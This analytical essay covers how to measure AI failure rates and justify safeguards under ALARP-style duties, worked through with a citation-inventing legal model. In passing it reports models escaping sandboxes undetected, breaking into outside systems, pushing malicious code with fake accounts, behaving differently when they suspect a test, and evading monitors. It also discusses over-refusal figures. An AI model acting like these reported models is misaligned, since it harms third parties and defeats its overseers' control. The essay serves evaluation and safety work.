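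The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case has to show that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level, and the company's own governance bodies decide whether it does. The company has presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and in an earlier version of the framework it warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did.

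The European code, by contrast, gives a company fewer obligations, for instance on publishing summaries and giving outside evaluators access, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Pointing to a dangerous model doesn't reduce these obligations. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared, and the company must have no good grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

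### Which of these duties covers an invented citation?

The table applies the four questions to the main texts.

| Text | Does cost count? | Fixed ceiling? | Comparison | Who must show what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Unclear, but perhaps through "reasonably" | No number, but the residual risk must be acceptable | What is technically feasible | Provider documents its case and usually certifies itself |
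| Code of Practice | Not expressly, though measures should be proportionate to the risk | The company's own criteria | Often the state of the art | Company justifies its decision to the AI Office |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Left to the developer | None | The developer's own framework | Developer publishes its framework and follows it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Barely mentioned | No number, but a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Partly other companies' models | Staff satisfy the advisory group, and leadership decides |

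None of these duties is likely to cover citations invented by the legal research model that the developer sells to law firms. The model is not a high-risk system under the AI Act when private lawyers use it. A false precedent can ruin a case, but it falls outside California's act because it will not kill 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, and it falls even further short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The European code lists a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, but only as a possible source of a systemic risk.

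If the developer sells the same model to courts, Article 9 will apply from December 2027, provided the developer releases the model after that date or significantly changes its design. Until then, and for all its other customers, it must do whatever general contract and negligence law requires, so a law firm that wants a definite limit on invented citations will have to negotiate one.

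## Measuring a model's failure rate before and after a fix

Suppose a law firm does negotiate a limit, and the developer promises that its legal research model will invent no more than one case in 10,000 answers. The developer adds the database check and announces that invented citations are now rare. The firm cannot tell from the announcement whether the developer has kept its promise. It needs the model's failure rate with and without the check. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. A duty to minimize risk that sets no numerical limit requires the same measurement, because nobody can weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit without estimating how many failures it prevents.

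### What counts as an invented citation?

A case that never existed is an invented citation, but the term might also cover a real judgment with a made-up quotation, or a real case cited for something it did not decide. Any of these could embarrass a lawyer in court, but a check that only looks up case names would miss the last two. A developer that counts all three will therefore report a higher failure rate, and a smaller improvement from the check, than one that counts only non-existent cases. Either definition can be reasonable if the developer writes it down before testing and uses it for both measurements.

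One way to test a definition of failure is to have two people grade the same answers separately. Suppose each marks 20 of 1,000 answers as failures, but they have only 10 of those in common. They agree on 98 percent of the answers, mostly because both passed 970 of them, but they disagree on 20 of the 30 that at least one of them marked as failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is 0.49. These graders need clearer rules for borderline answers before anyone relies on their counts.

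In a large test the grader is often another model, and its mistakes can hide an improvement. Suppose the legal model invents a case in 0.1 percent of answers, and the grader catches all of these but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the sound answers. The measured failure rate is then about 0.6 percent. If the database check removes nine-tenths of the real failures, the measured rate drops only to about 0.51 percent, so a 90 percent reduction looks like one of about 15 percent. A grader that misses failures makes the model look safer than it is. The developer can estimate both kinds of error by having people check the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest.

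### Out of how many?

The same failures can produce very different rates depending on the denominator. If the model invents a case in one of every 1,000 answers, and a lawyer needs 20 answers to prepare a brief, about 2 percent of briefs will involve an invented case. A lawyer who asks 2,000 questions a year has an 86 percent chance of receiving at least one invented case. A contract that specifies a failure rate of "0.1 percent" without naming the denominator could mean 0.1 percent of answers, of briefs, or of lawyers each year.

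Rates per answer can be especially misleading for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model took certain unwanted actions, aimed at completing the user's task, in less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. If a task takes 200 completions and each carries a 0.01 percent risk, about 2 percent of tasks will include such an action.

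The denominator should also leave out cases in which the failure could not have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes two searches for cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After a fourth incident came to light in transcripts that this search had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. It found the same four incidents, or one in 120 million, and no others as serious. The rate was about 2,500 times lower because the second search was deliberately broad, not because Claude had become safer. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts in the second search showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look.

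Refusals complicate the count further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox without alerting the monitor in 45 percent of its attempts. For earlier models the share was below 15 percent. The calculation leaves out refusals, which made up 64 percent of Mythos 5.2's test episodes. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all episodes on the weakest one. The 45 percent figure is a better measure of what the model can do when it tries, while the 16 percent figure is a better measure of how often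 it escapes undetected when asked.

The legal research model could likewise invent fewer cases per question by declining more questions. A developer should therefore report the failure rate alongside over-refusal, which is how often a model's safeguards make it decline harmless requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes both in words for GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones.

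### Ordinary users and determined attackers

A failure rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a system misclassifies a randomly chosen input. The estimate requires an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input will occur in real use. Without one, the mix of test inputs can determine the measured failure rate.

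Suppose the legal model invents a case in 1 of every 2,000 answers about familiar areas of law and 1 of every 50 about obscure ones. If 5 percent of lawyers' questions concern obscure areas, the overall rate in use is about 0.15 percent. A test that splits its questions evenly between the two would give a rate of about 1 percent, nearly seven times as high, even though the model is the same and the grading is honest.

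Dong and colleagues also distinguish assessment testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use, from debug testing, which tries to find as many faults as possible. A developer needs both, but can't substitute the results of one for the other. If testers spend a month writing trick questions and the model fails on 30 percent of them, that doesn't mean it fails 30 percent of the time for ordinary lawyers. Nor does a low failure rate among ordinary lawyers show what happens when someone tries to make the model fail. The rate in ordinary use matters more for invented citations, because few lawyers want a false precedent, while the rate under attack matters more for help with a cyberattack.

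Testers should also state which safeguards were on. AISI ran its sandbox test with Mythos 5.2's safeguards off, and Anthropic turned off its usual cyber safeguards in the tests that led to the four break-ins. Testing without safeguards is sensible for learning what a model might do, but a duty to minimize concerns the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, so a developer also needs to measure the failure rate with them on.

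### With and without the check

To measure what the database check achieves, the developer can put the same 10,000 questions to the model with the check off and then on, so that neither test is harder. Suppose the model invents 80 cases without the check and 8 with it. The check has prevented 90 percent of the failures in the test, and this reduction is the benefit to use in an ALARP calculation. But the model still breaks the contract, in which the developer promised no more than 1 failure in 10,000 answers. Allowing for chance, 8 failures in the test suggest a true rate between 3 and 16 in 10,000.

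The questions must be ones that engineers did not use to build the safeguard. If they built the check by studying 500 complaints from lawyers, a perfect score on those 500 shows that they fixed the cases they knew about, but it is weak evidence that the check will work on the next 500. OpenAI tests Astra on both old and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure that old weaknesses have not returned, and it runs new automated attacks to look for others.

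Comparing two generations of a model is less informative than switching one safeguard on and off, because many things change between generations. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of data in its early training to the grading of its answers later. The improvement may be real, but the comparison does not show which change produced it. A duty holder would need to know which change worked to decide which safeguards to keep, as would a regulator asking why a rival has not adopted one.

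### A clean run of 1,000

Suppose the developer improves the check, tests it on 1,000 new questions and finds no invented cases. No finite test can show that the rate is zero, but the developer can calculate how high the rate could be without making that result surprising.

If the model fails with probability *p* on each question, and the questions are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce so clean a result less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives approximately

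*p* = 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a developer that sees no failures in 1,000 trials can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. If people use the model 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.3 percent means 30,000 failures a day. To support a rate below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million trials with no failures, and even at that rate there could be 10 failures a day.

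A single failure considerably increases the number of trials needed. The table gives the approximate number of independent trials that would support each rate with 95 percent confidence.

| Failures found | Below 0.3 percent | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 1,600 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 2,100 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 2,600 | 78,000 | 7.8 million |

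The law firm should therefore ask for at least 30,000 clean answers before it accepts that the developer has met the limit of one in 10,000. The developer should also choose the test size in advance. If it keeps adding questions after each failure and stops as soon as the numbers look good, it will pass more often than the 95 percent figure implies.

Small samples are just as imprecise when failures are common. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 percent. Nine failures are still enough to show that the behaviour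 was not a one-off.

### When trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a fresh, independent draw. Test writers often save effort by writing a few templates and changing the details, and a model that handles one version of a question correctly will probably handle the others too. Suppose the developer's 1,000 questions come from 50 templates with 20 versions each. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

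1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of versions per template and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, and the 1,000 questions are worth about 95 independent ones. A clean run then supports only a rate below about 3 percent, ten times the figure that the developer would get by ignoring the templates.

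Failures in use also cluster. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a setup error had connected supposedly isolated models to the internet. The risk was close to zero in most settings and far higher in one, a difference hidden by an average over hundreds of millions of transcripts. Running a million more trials in the safe settings would not have revealed the higher risk.

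Even a safeguard that rarely fails can be beaten by repeated attempts. If it fails once in every 1,000 attacks, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through. If it blocks all 1,000 attacks in a test, the developer still cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.3 percent, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of success. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed than their first.

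Developers can try to reach very low failure rates by stacking safeguards. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, a separate monitor also misses one in 1,000, and the two fail independently, together they miss one in a million. The developer could support each individual rate with 3,000 clean trials. But if the monitor misses a tenth of the requests that get past the filter, because the same clever wording gets past both, the combined rate is one in 10,000. The developer therefore has to test the monitor on requests that the filter missed, which are hard to find.

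### From 39 percent to 3.1 percent

The size of a change in failure rate matters, as Anthropic's figures for three of its models show. Anthropic ran the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which each one used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the rates as 39 percent for Mythos 5, 3.3 percent for the later Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The rate for Mythos 5.2 is far below that for Mythos 5 but only 0.2 percentage points below that for Opus 5.5.

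Percentages alone do not show how many scenarios were tested. For different possible numbers of scenarios, the table gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the true change in failure rate, assuming that the scenarios were independent and that each model faced the same number.

| Scenarios per model | Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fall of 26 to 46 points | Between a fall of 5.1 points and a rise of 4.7 |
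| 1,000 | Fall of 32 to 39 points | Between a fall of 1.7 points and a rise of 1.3 |
| 10,000 | Fall of 35 to 37 points | Between a fall of 0.7 points and a rise of 0.3 |
| 100,000 | Fall of 35 to 36 points | Fall of 0.05 to 0.35 points |

The first fall is far too large to be luck, even with only 100 scenarios, but the second could easily be noise. With 1,000 scenarios, the difference between 3.3 and 3.1 percent is two scenarios, 33 against 31. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take about 60,000 scenarios per model, and safety tests of this kind are usually much smaller. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Mythos Preview, gives an idea of the scale, though for a different test. It describes the main behavioural audit as 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. With about two sessions per scenario, the sessions were probably not independent.

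So Anthropic has good evidence that the later models misbehave much less in this test than Mythos 5 did, but almost none that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5. The figures don't show that it is worse, either. If a developer had promised continual improvement, neither it nor a critic could use the comparison between those two models to show whether progress had continued.

The 3.1 percent is consistent with the 45 percent that AISI found for the same model, because the two figures measure different things. AISI told the model to try to escape and measured the share of attempts that succeeded undetected. Anthropic measured the share of scenarios in which the model used something from outside the sandbox, so a model that is good at escaping can still score low if it seldom does it.

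### Models that suspect a test

All the rates so far rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. AISI warns that models that recognise an evaluation may change their behaviour, making the results less reliable. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96 percent of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

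A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Still, a low measured failure rate could hide a much higher rate in real use. The measured rate is an average of the rate when the model suspects a test and the rate when it does not, weighted by how often each happens. Suppose the model suspects a test in 96 percent of scenarios and the measured rate is 3.1 percent. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate in real use is also 3.1 percent. If the model fails in 2 percent of the scenarios where it suspects a test, it must fail in about 30 percent of the others to produce the same average. If it never fails when it suspects a test, the other rate is 78 percent. The 96 percent and the 3.1 percent come from different tests, so none of these figures is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. They show that a low average is weak evidence of a low failure rate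 in real use when the model suspects a test in nearly all the scenarios.

Excluding the episodes in which the model writes that it suspects a test would leave only 40 out of 1,000. If the model fails in none of those 40, that would show only that its failure rate is below about 7 percent. Some of the 40 may also involve suspicion, because a model does not always write it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized".

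Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for suspicion of being tested that the model doesn't put in writing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

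In about 29 percent of transcripts earlier in 2026, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The figures of 29, 43 and 96 percent can't be treated as a trend, because they come from different tests and use two definitions. The rise from 32 to 43 percent is better evidence that awareness is growing, because both figures are on the same scale.

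cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic publishes little or nothing on how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in direction or in size. This seems the right complaint, because the direction is far from obvious. A model that suspects a test might behave well in order to pass it, or it might behave badly because it assumes that nobody real will suffer.

AISI's July incident is an example of the second possibility. AISI (2026) writes that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said,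 when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. A developer should therefore not subtract such cases from its failure count.

Newer models behaved better, and AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and greater awareness of being tested. The same doubt applies to any comparison between an older and a newer model. For the sandbox figures, greater awareness could easily account for a fall of 0.2 points. It is less likely to explain the whole fall from 39 to 3.3 percent, since awareness scores have risen by only a few points from one model to the next. That explanation would be more plausible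 if the sandbox test were much easier to recognise than the audits.

### Replaying real work

One response is to make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to give test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. For example, a model could fairly easily tell that a law firm with three employees and no old emails is fictional.

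A deployment simulation goes further by using real tasks. Before release, the developer gives the new model tasks that people gave to an earlier one and counts how often it misbehaves. The tasks resemble ordinary use because they come from it, and their mix reflects what people asked for, which gives the developer an operational profile. OpenAI ran such a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

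The strength of that evidence depends on the counts, which the overview does not give. A difference between five flags and ten could be chance, but one between 100 and 200 could not. Even 54,000 tasks without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 18,000, so the method suits common failures better than rare disasters. The tasks also came from inside OpenAI, whose staff may use a coding agent quite differently from how customers do. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a conversation because the new model may open a file that the old one never touched, and the developer then has to supply a convincing response.

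A monitor may also miss more of one model's failures than another's, so a drop in flags can overstate the drop in failures. The same overview reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes as it works, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. If a monitor caught 90 percent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45 percent of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if the two models misbehaved equally often. Weaker detection probably doesn't explain the whole drop in flags, because OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade, and its other alignment tests also found Astra better behaved. A developer could check by planting known failures in the replayed tasks and measuring how many its monitor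 catches for each model.

OpenAI published its simulated result on 3 September 2026, the day it released Astra, so it could not yet compare the result with what customers experienced. The overview compares two models and does not predict a rate, so it is evidence that Astra did better on replayed work but not that simulated rates match real ones. To test whether they match, a developer would have to publish a predicted rate and later compare it with the observed one, using the same definition, denominator and monitor. If it predicted 20 failures per 100,000 tasks and found 60, the law firm would have reason to multiply the next forecast by about three. Some error is likely even with a perfect simulation, because people give a more capable model harder work.

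### Counting failures after release

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release remains necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It wants more emphasis on staged release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction by monitoring all of Astra's external work that uses tools. It says this monitoring takes significant computing power.

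Real use quickly provides the sample sizes that tests lack. If a model will eventually have 10 million uses a day, releasing it to 1 percent of users produces 100,000 uses a day, or 3 million in a month. That is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million, if the developer sees no failures and would have noticed any. The developer also doesn't have to make these uses look realistic, as it would with test cases.

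The difficulty is noticing failures. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts, including the one containing the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found those transcripts only in August, while collecting material for an outside evaluator. The number of failures that monitoring finds is therefore a minimum, unless the developer knows how many its monitor misses. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening.

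Invented citations are easier to measure because anyone can look up a case. Every month, the developer could check a random sample of 30,000 released answers against a database of judgments, and the law firm could do the same with its own files. If a lawyer finds an invented case before it reaches a court, the harm is small and the developer can learn from it. But when a failure could kill thousands of people, a developer cannot wait for it to happen a few times before estimating the rate.

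## Showing that no reasonable further measure was left out

A developer can have a low failure rate and still not have minimized the risk, because it may have left out a cheap safeguard. To judge whether the developer was right to add no more safeguards, a reviewer needs a record of what else the developer could have done.

### The record of options

The record should cover every measure the developer considered, including those it rejected. For each one, a reviewer should ask for:

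- its tested effect on the failure rate, both alone and in combination with the other measures
- its cost to the developer and to users
- the date when the developer first considered it
- the decision, with a reason for every refusal

Safety engineers have proposed something like this for machine learning since at least 2021. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. To claim under these templates that the risk from a machine-learning component is ALARP, a developer has to consider every design measure that could make the component safer. Examples include combining several models, making the system monitor itself, and testing more. The supporting evidence includes brainstorming by qualified people and results showing what each control would achieve and cost. Bloomfield and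 colleagues accept that a measure may be impracticable, for instance because it is too expensive to verify or makes the system respond too slowly.

Reasons like these need numbers so that reviewers can dispute them. If the developer of the legal research model writes that the database check added four seconds to each answer, rather than that it "made answers too slow", a reviewer can ask whether lawyers would mind the wait.

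The list may also be too short, since a developer never has to justify rejecting a measure that none of its staff proposed. A reviewer can test this quickly by checking whether the record mentions a few safeguards that rivals or researchers have published.

### From removing the hazard to withholding the model

The table applies the safety engineers' order, from removing a hazard to warning about it, to two failure modes.

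| Measure | Invented citations | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | Helps little, because models also invent facts after training on accurate text | Remove documents that teach the dangerous knowledge |
| Train the model's behaviour | Reward the model for admitting that it knows of no case | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Check every citation against a database | Block dangerous questions and answers |
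| Limit access | Sell only to firms that agree to check citations | Give full abilities only to vetted researchers |
| Monitor and warn | Sample released answers and alert lawyers to errors | Watch for suspicious use and suspend accounts |
| Delay or withhold release | Wait until the check works | Keep the model private |

Withholding the model comes last here, even though it removes the risk completely, because it also removes all of the model's benefits. A developer should turn to it when everything else leaves too much risk. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering it when a developer can find no practicable control. They also suggest a limited deployment, so that the developer can gain confidence before expanding.

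*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022), which covers models that write computer code, recommends ALARP as the basis for choosing safeguards. It separates safeguards that developers could build immediately from those that need long research or significant resources. The first group may have the most immediate effect, but the paper notes that a safeguard's ease of use does not reflect how severe the corresponding risk is. A developer that starts with the first group and stops there could end up with a long list of warnings and usage rules and no change to the model itself.

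### Three options

Suppose a model fails 400 times per million uses, people use it 10 million times a year, and each failure causes $2,000 of harm. That makes 4,000 failures and $8 million of harm a year. The developer has three possible safeguards. The table adds them one at a time and shows the verdict on each at disproportion factors of 3 and 10.

| Safeguard added | Failures per million afterwards | Extra yearly cost | Extra harm averted | Cost divided by harm averted | At a factor of 3 | At a factor of 10 |
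|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $1 million | $6 million | 0.17 | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| B | 40 | $4 million | $1.2 million | 3.3 | May refuse | Must adopt |
| C | 30 | $5 million | $0.2 million | 25 | May refuse | May refuse |

A developer that adopts only measure A has prevented three-quarters of the failures. It has complied if the factor is 3, but if the factor is 10 it has broken its duty, even if no rival's model fails less often.

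Small changes can also reverse the verdict on B. If each failure causes $2,250 of harm instead of $2,000, B averts $1.35 million of harm and the developer must adopt it even at a factor of 3. If B's cost does not rise with use, the developer can refuse it at 10 million uses a year but not at 11.2 million, so the record needs to include a date for the next review.

The developer also has to assess each safeguard separately. Together, B and C cost $9 million and avert $1.4 million in harm, a ratio of 6.4. If a developer may refuse safeguards that cost more than 5 times the harm they avert, it could refuse both by presenting them as a package, even though it would have to adopt B if it assessed B alone.

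The value of a safeguard depends on which others are already in place. B removes 60 percent of the failures that remain after A. If B would also remove 60 percent of the original 4,000 failures, it would avert $4.8 million in harm on its own, more than it costs. Added after A, it averts only a quarter of that. A developer that tests each safeguard only in isolation will therefore overestimate what the whole set achieves.

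A developer can avoid confusion by starting with the safest combination and justifying each removal. Dropping C saves $5 million and adds $0.2 million of harm, which is acceptable at either factor. Dropping B as well saves another $4 million and adds $1.2 million of harm, which is acceptable only at a factor of 3. If the developer instead kept B and dropped A, it would save $1 million and add $2.4 million of harm, which it couldn't justify at all.

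The cost column should include more than the developer's own spending. If B also blocks 2 percent of harmless uses, the 200,000 refusals a year, at $10 of lost time each, add $2 million to its cost. If B blocks 0.1 percent, refusals add only $100,000. The column should also include lost ability, extra computing and delay, but the developer must subtract the harm that the delay prevents. Holding back the unprotected model to install A avoids about $670,000 of harm a month.

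### Fewer wrong answers, fewer answers

Over-refusal is an especially important drawback of measures against invented facts, because a model can always avoid a wrong answer by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
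| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |

The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer right ones, which is a very good trade for almost any user. The two models differ in other ways too, so the figures don't isolate the effect of declining to answer. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

As a model becomes more cautious, it probably loses more right answers for each error it avoids. A well-designed model first withholds its lowest-confidence answers, and most of those are wrong. The answers it withholds after that are more often right.

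*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's summary, shows that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none, which is why filtering data does so little to prevent hallucination. Later stages of training could correct this, but OpenAI argues that the usual tests discourage it because they count only right answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that admits ignorance always scores zero. OpenAI proposes a remedy it calls "straightforward", which is to deduct more for a confident error than for an admission of uncertainty. Trying a new scoring rule takes little effort, so a developer that still selects its models on accuracy alone should have to explain why.

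Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, provides more recent figures. The lowest "hallucination rate" on the test is 4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so Argon is wrong on at most 4 percent of all questions.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. The benchmark's net score adds points for right answers and deducts them for wrong ones. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which together imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. A user who switched from Fable 5.1 to Carbon would therefore avoid about 17 wrong answers per 100 questions but lose about 9 right ones. That loss is much larger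 than in OpenAI's comparison, but a lawyer who needs reliable citations might still accept it, while someone collecting ideas for further research might not.

The best available result has improved quickly. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, the highest net score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The leading score is now 21 points higher, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. A developer can therefore no longer defend a score of 33 as the best anyone could do. A rival's score shows that a better result is possible but not how to get it, so a reviewer can fairly ask what the developer has done to find out.

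### A filter that became much cheaper

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how quickly the cost of a single safeguard can fall. They are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution".

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the original filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from real traffic. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the added refusals and computing had made the system less practical to deploy. They tested an old-style system and three newer designs, and had people try to break each one.

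A breach counted as high-risk when a tester found a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk breaches | Attack queries | Breaches per million queries | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
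| Filter that reads each answer with its question | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system saves compute by examining only some traffic closely. It starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model already produces while writing its answer, which takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier that takes more compute, and the system then combines the two scores. In tests on stored attacks, the probe and the classifier worked especially well together because their mistakes were more independent than those of two classifiers, which tests of each part alone would not have revealed.

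The fall in cost is large and clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. If the final system were no stronger than the old one, testers would find about 3.7 breaches in 198,000 queries on average, and they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the testers' rewards between rounds, and the filters protected different models. Some further evidence of improvement is that testers found four methods that got the old system to answer all eight questions in that much detail, and none that did so with the final system.

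The final system refuses 0.05 percent of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073 percent that Cunningham and colleagues measured when they tested their own version of the old design. The paper reports the 0.05 percent rate in its abstract and compares it in the text with the 0.38 percent from 2025, which makes the improvement in over-refusal look larger. The two-stage filter refuses even less than the final system, but costs about eight times as much to run. In 10 million uses, the final system would refuse about 1,400 more than the two-stage filter. Some of those refusals would be correct, because real traffic includes misuse.

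Cunningham and colleagues' comparison is close to the record a reviewer should ask for, since it includes the protection, refusals and compute use of the rejected designs as well as the chosen one. It includes no value for the harm averted, so a reviewer can't use it to determine whether any of the designs satisfies ALARP.

A developer might reasonably have refused this kind of filter in January 2025 because it added almost a quarter to running costs. By January 2026 that reason had largely gone. The same fall in cost would reverse the verdict on C in the three-option example. If C's entire $5 million cost were computing and fell to 3.5 percent of that, C would cost $175,000 and still avert $200,000 of harm. The developer would then have to adopt it at any factor of 1 or more, although C had the worst ratio in the table and the risk had not changed.

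### Removing knowledge before training

Classifiers are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's outputs, but they leave it in the model. Filtering the training data comes earlier in the order because the model never learns much of that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from some models' training data. They then measured what the models knew with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

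The strongest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The two-stage version, which sends documents with suspicious keywords to a small classifier, used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. Filtered models did much worse on the threat-related questions, scoring no better than chance on one version of the test, but showed no clear loss of unrelated knowledge.

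Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Other methods of suppressing knowledge usually fail after a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of threat-related text.

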